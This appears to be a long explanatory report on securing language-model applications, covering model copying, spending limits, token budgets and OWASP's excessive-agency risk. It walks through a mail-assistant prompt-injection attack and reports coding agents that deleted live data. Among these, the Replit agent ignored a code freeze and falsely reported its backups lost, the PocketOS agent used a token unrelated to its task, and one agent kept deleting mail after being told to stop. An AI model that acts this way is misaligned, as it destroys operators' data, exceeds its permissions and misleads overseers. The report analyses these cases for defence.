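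Using a model's answers to train an imitation can also be cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers openly trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples, which cost less than $500 to generate with an OpenAI model. In their small blind comparison, people rated the two models' answers about equally good. That test doesn't show that Alpaca matched the original on harder work, but Alpaca did learn to follow instructions in a similar way.

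Google's threat analysts reported in February 2026 that they had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini. According to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*, one campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get the model to reveal its reasoning. This reasoning is useful for copying because a new model trained on it can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. Google considers such copying intellectual property theft and says it violates the terms of service. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* notes that the copiers use legitimate access, so a provider can't find them by looking for stolen keys.

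The number of requests is no better a guide. The attack on the tyre shop's key involved nearly six times as many calls as that copying campaign, and it took two hours. Someone copying a model could spread 100,000 prompts across 100 accounts over 50 days. Each account would then send 20 prompts a day, fewer than many ordinary users send. To detect this, a provider would have to compare prompts across accounts and recognise that they belong to the same campaign.

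### Does copying belong with runaway cost?

OWASP groups model copying with denial of wallet, which is partly right from a provider's point of view. Quotas force a copier to work more slowly or open more accounts, and usage records help expose both kinds of abuse. The two also overlap when a copier buys stolen access, because the account's owner then pays for the copier's training data.

OWASP's grouping of model copying with unbounded consumption fails when the copier is a paying customer who stays within every limit. The provider earns money from the queries, and the harm is a competing product, which doesn't appear on any computing bill. OWASP's list of remedies reflects this difference by including watermarking, which puts a detectable pattern into a model's output so that the provider can later recognise unauthorised use. Watermarking can help prove copying, but it doesn't limit computing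 costs.

Copying poses little risk to a business that rents its model. Suppose someone collected 52,000 answers from the online shop's assistant, as many as Alpaca needed. At 2,360 tokens per question and $3 per million tokens, ignoring the higher price of output, the shop would pay about $370, and the copier would learn how to answer questions about parcels. If the shop had instead trained its own model on years of expert advice to customers, the same answers would still cost it about $370 but could be worth far more to a competitor.

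## Which limits on consumption work, and what do they cost?

An organisation can limit a language model application's consumption at several points, from the text sent in a single call to the monthly bill. A limit in the host's code can stop a looping agent but not a thief who calls the provider directly with a stolen key. A cap on the organisation's account with the provider covers both, but may stop every application on that account when the cap takes effect.

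| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | A huge message, file or tool result | A short puzzle that takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning |
| Output cap | One very long response | Many calls that each stay under the cap |
| Timeout | A call or task that runs too long | Fast calls, or many calls at once |
| Step limit | A loop within one task | A few very large calls |
| Session budget | A task or conversation that uses too many tokens, whatever the cause | An attacker who keeps opening new sessions |
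| Per-user quota | One customer who uses far more than the rest | Many accounts, or a decoy that innocent customers trigger |
| Token-based rate limit | A sudden burst of use | Steady use just below the limit, all month |
| Account spending cap | Further spending from any source, including a stolen key | Whatever the account spends before the cap takes effect |

OWASP's 2025 entry lists most of these among its remedies in some form. An input limit has to cover everything that enters the context. If the shop checks only the length of customers' messages, a tool can still add a delivery note of any size to the context.

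Limits on individual calls leave a lot of room even when a developer combines them. Suppose the shop allows ten calls per question, 1,000 output tokens per call and 1,000 tokens per tool result. Its first call has 1,000 input tokens, and each round can add up to 2,000 more. Over ten calls the input can reach

10 × 1,000 + 45 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens

and the output can add another 10,000. An ordinary question uses 2,360 tokens, so a question can cost about 47 times the normal amount without breaking any of the three limits. A session budget of 20,000 tokens would remove most of that slack.

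Timeouts are a weak limit on spending because software can run up charges quickly. The ledger agent made 15,000 calls and ran up $50,000 in under an hour. At that pace, a five-minute limit would have allowed about 1,250 calls and $4,200 in charges. Timeouts are more useful against a single slow response, as when logic puzzles kept GPT-5.5 reasoning for dozens of minutes.

### Why counting requests fails

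OWASP's 2025 entry describes rate limiting as restricting how many requests one source can make in a given time. That works when requests cost roughly the same. At $3 per million tokens, ignoring the higher price of output, the question about order 4417 costs $0.007. The hundred-call agent run calculated earlier costs $15.45, about 2,200 times as much, but it can also start with a single user request.

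A user limited to twenty requests an hour can cost the operator 14 cents or $309 in that hour, depending on what they ask for. Even a limit of one request an hour would not guarantee a cost under $10.

Providers have partly dealt with this by counting tokens as well. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest standard limits are 1,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens, using the full input allowance alone costs $6 a minute. An account on Anthropic's Start tier, which has a $500 monthly spending cap, could reach that cap in 83 minutes without exceeding its rate limits.

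A token count can also miss much of the cost. Anthropic doesn't count text read from the cache toward the input limit, although customers still pay a reduced price for it. In the hundred-call run, only 101,000 of the 5.15 million input tokens would count. With a 90% discount on cached text, the uncounted tokens would make up 83% of the $1.82 bill. A looping agent that rereads its own history can therefore stay within the input limit while its bill grows.

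Anthropic also limits how fast usage can grow. Each minute, an account can exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount. This would slow down a thief on a normally quiet account, but successful calls raise the peak, so the thief's own usage gradually loosens the limit. Google has tried a more direct measure, rate limits on spending. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), it added them to its Gemini documentation in June, with caps that depend on the customer's billing history.

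### Which providers stop spending, and which only warn

A spending alert sends a message and lets requests continue, while a hard cap makes them fail. The difference has surprised customers, partly because the same setting has been described as both. OpenAI introduced monthly project limits in May 2024 and stated in its interface that requests over the limit would be rejected. Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote that it was "finally safe to ship a weird public demo" without risking bankruptcy. But a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of the project budget as a "soft" threshold beyond which requests continue.

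OpenAI now offers both kinds. Its *Spend limits* describes hard limits for a project or a whole organisation, but the customer has to turn them on. Mistral, a French AI company, lets customers set a monthly spending limit for each workspace and also caps tokens per month, according to its *Usage limits*.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has been slower to offer a simple cap for Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* says that alerts "do not stop spend" and advises customers to write a small program that withdraws permission to call the models when a budget alert arrives. But AWS typically updates its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours, so the program may act half a day late. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* gives two options for limiting individual employees' spending. Using exact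 billing data that is about an hour old costs about $3.50 a month, and reading the call logs in near real time costs about $15.50.

Spending alerts may also miss some charges. In *Bedrock and a hard place*, Speed (2026) reports that a reader of The Register ran up $30,141.33 in Bedrock charges in April while trying out Claude. The reader had set AWS's anomaly detection to warn of unusual spending of $100 or more. AWS (2026) announced in August that this tool now covers other companies' models, such as Claude, so it probably wasn't monitoring the reader's charges in April.

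| Service | What can stop requests | Delays and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hard limits on a project or organisation, if the customer turns them on | A small overrun while the limit takes effect |
| Anthropic | Monthly cap on each standard tier, plus lower limits that the customer can set | No monthly cap on custom contracts; a limit on the default workspace can miss some usage |
| Google's Gemini API | Caps on each project and on the billing account | About ten minutes for project caps; batch jobs and agent sessions can overrun |
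| Amazon Bedrock | A program the customer writes; AWS also has project spend limits in limited release | Budget figures update 8 to 12 hours apart |
| Microsoft's Azure | A spending limit on the whole subscription | The subscription stays off until the next billing cycle |

The Azure entry comes from a Microsoft FAQ, and customers should check that their type of subscription offers the limit. Microsoft's cost guide for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, describes tracking and alerts instead of a limit. In an older post on Microsoft Tech Community, the writer says customers had repeatedly asked for a hard stop on Azure's OpenAI service and suggests putting a gateway in front of it.

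### What a delay costs

The likely overrun is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The South Korean startup described earlier lost about $3,500 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost about $583 and a twelve-hour delay about $42,000.

Google's announcement of project caps, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, says that users "are responsible for overages" during the ten-minute gap. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys. Some of those charges may have been delayed billing for earlier use.

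Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear, so Google applies the spend cap using estimates based on list prices. The cap blocks new requests, but requests already under way finish and add to the bill. The cap isn't available to customers who buy through a reseller, as the owner of the unused 2018 key did. If someone lifts the cap to restore service, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

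Prepayment seems safer because usage draws on money already in the account. Google's *Billing*, a guide to paying for the Gemini API, says the balance can still go negative if usage runs ahead of the billing system, in which case Google takes the shortfall out of the next purchase. Customers can also turn on automatic top-ups, which bring back the risk of runaway spending unless they set a monthly maximum for the top-ups.

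### When the cap is too high, or works too well

A provider's default cap may be far above what a small business can afford. Google caps new paying accounts at $250 a month, but automatically raises the cap to at least $20,000 once an account has paid $1,000 in total, including for other Google cloud products, and 30 days have passed since its first payment. The Brazilian tyre shop normally paid $44 a month. If it had paid that since publishing its key in 2021, it would have spent about $2,600 by the time of the attack and probably qualified for the higher cap. Its $14,000 loss would then have been within the limit. Anthropic's standard caps also rise from $1,000 on the middle tier to $200,000 on the next.

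A low cap can turn a denial of wallet attack into an ordinary denial of service. If the online shop sets a monthly limit of $500 and an attacker uses it up on the second, the assistant may be off until the first of the next month. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working at once. Setting a separate limit for each project reduces this damage, because an experiment that overspends can then exhaust only its own allowance.

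Amazon's new project limits show how disruptive enforcement can be. AWS says they suit experiments and live applications that can tolerate a brief pause. Reaching the limit stops everything in the project, including databases and websites unrelated to any model. If the customer takes no action for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. About four days before the account would reach its limit, an optional control shuts down whatever costs most. If that is a customised model running on reserved capacity, AWS deletes the model's parameters and the customer has to train it again.

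The host's code also has to handle the refusal properly. Anthropic returns the same error type for a spent monthly cap as for a temporary rate limit, although a separate code identifies the cause. A host that retries after a few seconds in both cases may keep retrying until the end of the month.

### Checking the balance or reserving the money

A budget inside the application avoids the provider's billing delay, but it can still fail if many calls arrive together. Suppose an application has $1 left when 50 calls start at once, each costing $0.40. If the application only checks whether any money is left, all 50 calls pass, because it hasn't recorded any of their costs yet. Together they cost $20, so the application overspends by $19. Khan's test program had the same fault.

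Sending calls one at a time limits overspending but doesn't prevent it, because a circuit breaker that adds up costs after each call can stop only the next one. If the budget is ten cents and the first call sends two million tokens, as the Mastra component did, the breaker acts only after the application has spent $6.

The host can instead reserve the maximum cost of each call before sending it. The first reservation of $0.40 leaves $0.60, the second leaves $0.20, and the host refuses the other 48 calls. The host has to check the balance and deduct the reservation in one indivisible step, or it could still reserve the same money for two calls.

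Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built this into a gateway that handles every model and tool call. For the shop's second call about order 4417, with an output cap of 1,000 tokens, it would work like this:

1. Reserve: the gateway counts 1,250 input tokens, adds the 1,000 that the model could write, and sets aside 2,250.
2. Send: it records that the call is starting, then sends it to the provider.
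3. Settle: the model writes only 60 tokens, so the gateway charges 1,310 and returns 940 to the budget.
4. Release: it checks the result before passing it to the agent.

At every moment,

budget = tokens spent + tokens reserved + tokens free

so spending can't exceed the budget as long as no call exceeds its reservation. This depends on the provider enforcing the output cap and reporting usage correctly. If a call does use more than it reserved, the gateway ends the run. If the connection fails midway, the gateway holds the reservation until it learns what happened, because a host that simply sent the call again might pay twice.

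Reservation also limits how many calls can run at once, because budget set aside for one call is unavailable to others. With 100,000 tokens left, the shop could run 44 such calls at once. If it raised the output cap to 32,000 tokens, each call would reserve 33,250 and only three could run together, even though each would still use about 1,310. Reservation is therefore much more practical with a realistic output cap.

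### Four limits against recorded attacks

Zhang, Xia and colleagues, whose padded search results made agents reread useless text, also tested a set of four limits in the host. All four apply before the next model call. Their middle setting works as follows:

- Size: no more than 20,000 input tokens in one call or 50,000 in a session.
- Growth: the input can't grow by more than 10,000 tokens from one call to the next. It also can't grow by more than three times the size of the first call, unless the increase is under about 2,000 tokens.
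- Steps: no more than five rounds of tool use in a row, three tool calls in a round, or 15 in total.
- Cost: no further calls once the session has cost more than $0.10.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks by feeding the token counts from each session to the limits, without calling a model again. The limits ended all 41 early, and did so at a stricter and a looser setting too. The growth limit ended most of the attacks and wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

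A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, a much simpler rule, also stopped the replayed attacks and caused no false alarms, but it acted later. About 26% of the attack got through before it took effect, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth limit. The simple ceiling may be good enough for a small team.

Replays can't show how an attacker would adapt, so the researchers also constructed seven sessions designed to evade particular limits. One grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, just under the growth limit, but triggered the size limit on the third turn. None of the seven cost more than $0.105, although an attacker could still start another session. In live tests, the limits intercepted 23 of 25 attacks. The provider rejected the other two as too large before they triggered any of the limits.

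The main drawback came from the step limit. The researchers ran 60 legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps, and the limit of five interrupted every one at the sixth step. A limit of five will always interrupt workflows that long, but a developer who tested only short tasks would have missed the problem. In a separate live test, all 20 harmless tasks finished, but they had only four steps each.

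The researchers then changed the rule so that a long run of steps counts against an agent only if its context is also growing abnormally. The revised step limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, while the unchanged $0.10 cost limit still interrupted seven. The full set of limits still stopped all 41 attacks.

### When a tighter budget costs more per task

A limit that interrupts a task near the end wastes what was already spent on it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 tasks with ten milestones each. Under a fixed budget of $0.10, the agent completed 13 tasks and was interrupted on nine others, each after it had passed nine milestones. It completed 22 when the host could raise the budget to $0.13 and then $0.16 after checking that the agent had reached certain milestones.

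Average spending per attempted task rose from $0.099 under the fixed budget to $0.113 under the flexible one. But total spending divided by the number of completed tasks was about 50% higher under the tighter, fixed budget, at $0.18 compared with $0.12.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the benefit of checking milestones from the benefit of a larger budget. A fixed budget of $0.16 might have worked just as well. Checking progress should matter more under attack, because an agent that only rereads padding would reach no milestones and get no extra money. The host has to check progress itself, since a poisoned tool could falsely report it.

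Restricting what the host keeps can be just as harmful. The researchers tested an agent on two providers with 12 tasks that required information from earlier tool results. When the host deleted old results, the agent completed only two tasks on each provider. When ordinary code replaced them with short factual summaries, it completed 10 tasks on one provider and 11 on the other.

### A budget for every part of a task

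Chen and colleagues go further and divide each task into parts before the agent starts. Each part gets one token allowance, based on what similar work used in normal runs. The agent can't get a new allowance by retrying or renaming a part. The host moves on only after checking the result in the business's own records, such as the order database. A tenth of the total budget is reserved for recovering interrupted work, with at most three attempts per task.

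They tested the controls on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, and on a few practice tasks. Without an attack, the controls had little effect. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks with or without them and used 0.2% more tokens with them. With the controls, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% without them, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

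Under attack, the savings varied widely. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without controls | Reduction with controls | Task success without controls | Task success with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | 76.9% | – | 3 points lower |
| Four 128 KiB messages added to the context | 274,700 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
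| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The attack injected only four errors, so even the agent without controls used just 22% more tokens than normal. That left little for a budget to save, so the 5.1% isn't evidence that budgets are nearly useless against loops. An agent that kept retrying for hours would have been a harder and more informative test.

The largest saving, 76.9%, was measured against an unprotected agent that had limits on steps and total running time but none of the new token budgets. The comparison shows that token controls help, but not that the full set of controls is necessary. A simple limit on the size of tool results might have achieved much of the same saving.

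When the context was padded, the controls saved tokens but reduced the success rate from 57% to 43%, a loss of about a quarter of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. An operator might accept this for questions about parcels, where the customer can ask again, but not for tasks that a person would have to redo after a failure.

Across all intensities, Qwen completed between 55% and 64% of tasks under the three attacks with the recovery pool, and between 21% and 31% without it. Qwen used less than 40% of the pool. Ending each task when its budget ran out would therefore have been much more harmful than the headline results suggest.

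The design also takes a lot of preparation. Someone has to define the parts of every task and a reliable check for each part, then collect normal runs to set the allowances. The shop could do this for parcel questions and refunds because its database records what happened. It would be much harder for an agent that does open-ended research, because no database can confirm that the work is complete.

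### Whose job is it?

Zhang and colleagues reported the rereading problem to several companies and software projects before publishing. The maintainers of the official Python code for the Model Context Protocol closed the report they received. They replied that limits on how tool results enter the model's context belong in the host application, because their code does not put the results back into the context. The other reports were still under review.

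The maintainers have a good argument, because a document search service can measure how much text it has returned but usually has no access to the user's task, what other tools have added, or how much money is left. The host has all this information and controls whether to make another call. A tool server can still help by returning short pages by default, but this offers no protection if an attacker controls the server.

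The researchers also looked in public code for MCP tools and connections for four kinds of safeguard: limits on size, on growth or request rate, on steps, and on cost. They examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found at least one working limit in 17. One repository limited cost, and none had all four kinds. An earlier scan of 3,830 repositories had found safeguards in only 1.9%, but it covered just a few files from each and missed 16 of the 17 repositories later found to have limits.

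These figures cover only the tools, which the maintainers say are the wrong place for the limit. The figures don't measure how many host applications have a budget, and an operator may set limits in a gateway or a configuration file that the public code doesn't include. Still, such a tool probably won't limit spending, so the host application has to.

The host can't enforce every limit, though, because only the provider can refuse calls made with a stolen key. OpenAI's hard limit is off until a customer turns it on, and Google's default cap may be many times what the customer normally spends, so someone in the organisation still has to choose a spending limit.

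## How does an application come to have more power than its task needs?

A usage limit doesn't restrict what an application does within that limit. The online shop's assistant could pay out a wrong refund in one call, well within a session budget of 20,000 tokens. This kind of harm falls under excessive agency. Excessive agency often starts when a developer, for convenience, installs a whole package for the one function the task requires or reuses a login that already works.

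### Three causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

Excessive functionality means the application has tools, or functions within a tool, that its task doesn't require. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents and installs a third-party package that can also change and delete them. In another, a team tries out a tool during development, chooses a better one and forgets to disconnect the first. Open-ended tools carry the same risk, because a tool meant to run one particular command may fail to block others.

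An application has excessive permissions when other systems let it do more than its task needs. A tool that only needs to read a database may log in with an account that can also add, alter and delete records. A tool may also serve every user through one powerful shared account, so that one person's request can open another person's files.

An application has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without an independent check. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

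Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse because both determine what an application can do, but functionality is set in the application itself, while permissions are set in the systems it logs in to. If the shop's developer removes the refund function from the assistant, the model can no longer request a refund, but the assistant's login to the payment system may still allow refunds, so anyone who steals that login could issue them.

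Permissions can also widen when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the shop's assistant can't issue refunds but can send requests to a finance agent that can. If the finance agent checks only that a request came from another of the shop's agents, a customer can use the assistant to get a refund they aren't entitled to.

### The mail assistant

OWASP works through the example of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The task requires reading messages, but the package the developer chose can also send them. An attack goes like this:

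1. The attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions.
2. The assistant fetches the email to summarise it, which puts the instructions into the model's context.
3. The model follows them and searches the inbox for sensitive information.
4. The model requests a new email to the attacker's address with the results in it, and the host sends it.

The first three steps use only the power to read, which the assistant needs, but the last step depends on power it doesn't need. OWASP offers a fix for each cause.

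| Fix | Cause it removes | What happens at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a package that can only read mail | Functionality | The model has no sending function to request |
| Log in to the mail service with read-only access | Permissions | The mail service refuses to send the message |
| Have the user review each draft and press "send" | Autonomy | The draft waits, and the user can notice the strange address |

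The email goes out only if the assistant has a way to send it, the mail service permits it and nobody stops it, so a fix that removes any one of these conditions is enough. Removing the send function can fail if the assistant also has a general tool such as a command line, because the model could use the stored login to send mail another way. Requiring approval works only if a person reads every draft carefully. Read-only access avoids both problems because the mail service enforces it, and it is probably the best single fix for this task.

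If an assistant also answers mail, sending is part of its task, so neither the function nor the permission to send would be excessive. The developer would instead have to rely on approval or on restricting whom the assistant can write to.

OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the assistant can send mail, but classes this as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it. With a limit of five emails an hour, the first email could still contain a password.

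Even the read-only assistant could leak information. If a summary contained the address of an image on the attacker's server, with private text added to the address, the user's mail program could send that text to the attacker by loading the image. Invicti notes that a different entry in the 2026 list covers programs that automatically fetch outside material mentioned in a model's output.

### Trigger and condition

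OWASP's definition applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it separates what triggers a harmful action from what makes the action possible.

The shop's refund function could be called wrongly because of an attack, a model error or an ambiguous request. A delivery note might contain a hidden instruction to pay the customer, or the model might misread the shop's policy on late parcels. A customer might also write, "Can you sort out the delivery charge?", meaning only that they want it explained. The shop loses the same money in each case, and each is possible because the application has had the power to issue refunds since the developer installed the payment package.

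A better model or filter makes some triggers rarer, but removing the refund function prevents any trigger from causing a payout, including those nobody has thought of. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, because an application can have far too much power for months before anything triggers its misuse.

The following three incidents, like the 188 cases Cyera collected, had no attacker. In each, a coding agent reportedly deleted something its operators needed.

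### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that builds software from descriptions in plain language. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an app. By the time of the incident, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

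The agent had direct access to the app's only database, which held both test data and live data. Lemkin's team had assumed the two were separate. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted the live records, which covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

It then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't restore any of them. Lemkin did recover the data, though a less persistent customer might have given up. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be why it gave the wrong answer.

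Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company began separating test databases from live ones and restricting the agent to the test side by default. It also announced a mode in which users can discuss plans without the agent changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app, although users with an older type of database must create it themselves when they publish.

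### Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent made by Amazon. In the Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers let Kiro change a live system in mid-December. They said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the system runs. This caused a 13-hour interruption.

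Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. A second person would normally have to approve such a change, but the engineers hadn't required that. One senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has specified what the engineers asked Kiro to do, so this is the least well documented of the three incidents.

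Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation and attributes the interruption to a user's error in configuring a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Nobody has reported lost data. The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false".

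### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long first-hand account about 30 hours after the incident, and Railway, the hosting company involved, also published one. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers.

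The agent needed a Railway access token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone and its backups no longer appeared to be available.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings had disappeared. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping rental companies piece together the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

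Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company later recovered all the data. It keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

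Crane says that every Railway token had complete power, but Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to a single project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious" which type to choose, and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because most of the limits that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows. A token for managing domains on the live project could presumably still have deleted the live database, while one limited to staging could not.

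Crane also relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This account fits the known facts, but it is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a model produces such explanations afterwards from the text available to it. The Replit agent's claim about its backups shows how wrong an agent can be about its own actions. One of the rules the Cursor agent quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests, since it prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code.

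Such accidents still happen with more capable models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Much less detail is public about either case than about PocketOS.

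### Which causes apply?

| Incident | Functionality | Permissions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Doubtful, since building an app requires database commands | Yes, the agent could reach live data during development | Yes, it could delete data without approval, and only text told it to stop |
| Kiro | Unclear, because the exact task is unknown | Yes, and Amazon agrees | Yes, if the engineers skipped the usual approval; Amazon disagrees |
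| PocketOS | Partly, since a general command line let the agent send any web request | Yes, a token for managing domains could delete storage | Yes, one request deleted live data with no confirmation |

Excessive permissions are the clearest cause in all three cases. Excessive functionality is harder to judge because coding agents have broad tasks. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools such as a command line, but a coding agent without one would struggle to run the programs it writes. Its operator therefore has to rely more on restricting permissions and requiring approval than the mail assistant's developer does.

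The disagreement over Kiro's autonomy is partly about what "autonomy" means. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon seems to mean that the agent didn't override any control. In OWASP's sense, an agent has too much autonomy whenever it can take a high-impact action that nobody independently checks, even if an engineer set it up that way.

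Amazon's own remedy supports the wider reading. Among other safeguards, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* also treats the incident as a failure to review an AI tool's work. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

Requiring human approval might not have saved PocketOS, because the agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. An engineer would have had to look up the string to learn whether the volume belonged to the test system or the live one.

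### Ordinary access-control failures, or something new?

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The remedies support Amazon's argument, because software teams were separating test data from live data, restricting credentials and reviewing each other's changes long before they had language models.

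Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that an agent acts faster, often has a poor idea of what a command will affect, and tends to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. These are general observations without measurements, and people also make destructive mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database.

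Each party has an interest in where the blame falls. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames the permissions. Railway, which sells hosting, admits faults of its own but emphasises how agents behave. Crane, who lost the data, blames both Cursor and Railway, although Crane's company had left the token in a readable file.

The way the PocketOS agent got its token is the best evidence that agents create a new problem. A conventional script uses only the credentials its author named, but an agent can open an unrelated file, recognise a token and write a request that nobody planned. Its permissions therefore include those of every credential it can read, even if nobody meant to grant them. A list of the logins that PocketOS had deliberately given its agent would not have included the token the agent used to do the damage.

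Only one of the three incidents supports this argument. The Replit agent used access that the service had given it, and Kiro, by all accounts, used its operator's permissions. An over-powerful token in an ordinary file is also an old problem, and a thief or a careless colleague could have misused it just as badly. The agent changes the chance that something will find the token and use it. Measuring that change would require comparing how often agents and engineers make destructive mistakes in similar work, and neither Amazon nor Railway offers such a comparison.

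All three agents appear to have been trying to repair something, a common feature that an ordinary permissions audit might miss. The Replit agent was reacting to empty query results, Kiro to an unspecified issue, and the PocketOS agent to a mismatched credential. Deleting something and rebuilding it is often a sensible repair on a test system, where the data is disposable. On a live system, the same approach destroys data or interrupts a service.

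In these cases the attempted repair did the damage, which raises a problem for Larry Maccherone's approach. He prefers fast feedback to tight restrictions so that agents can repair their own faults, and he told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", provided that it is directed at the right thing.

Fast feedback also works only if people have time to act on it. Crane's database disappeared in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another case, in which a coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. An alert would have reached the owner after most of the files were gone. Railway's 48-hour delay makes Maccherone's approach more practical, since someone who notices a deletion the next morning can still undo it.

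## What restrains an agent's power to act?

The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so designers can't rely on a person stepping in. The limits have to be in place before the agent starts. They range from restricting the agent's tools to keeping backups in case everything else fails.

### An instruction is not a permission

Suppose the shop keeps the refund function but adds "Never issue refunds" to the assistant's standing instructions. The model reads that instruction in the same sequence as the customer's message and the delivery note. The instruction makes the model less likely to call the refund function, but if it does, the basic host loop runs the call. With an enforced permission, the host or the payment system blocks the refund whatever the model has read.

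For this reason, Microsoft calls standing instructions useful but unenforceable. Replit's agent deleted live data despite eleven written warnings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued after being told to stop.

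*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that defensive prompts made models less likely to call a web tool for a harmful task, though they still made some unsafe calls. The paper also notes that a model can write a refusal and still make the prohibited call, so a safe-looking reply doesn't prove that the model made no such call.

Stricter wording can also interfere with the task. In tests of agents that operate phones, *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) had models work through four steps before answering any permission request. The agents almost stopped granting unneeded permissions, but they also refused many that their tasks required.

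### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access their task requires. Least agency similarly limits an agent's autonomy to what its task requires.

Two versions of the shop's assistant could hold the same credential, which allows refunds of up to $20. One issues a refund as soon as the model requests it, while the other waits for an employee to confirm. Their privileges are identical, but the first has more agency. A third version that searched for late parcels overnight and refunded customers who never asked would have even more.

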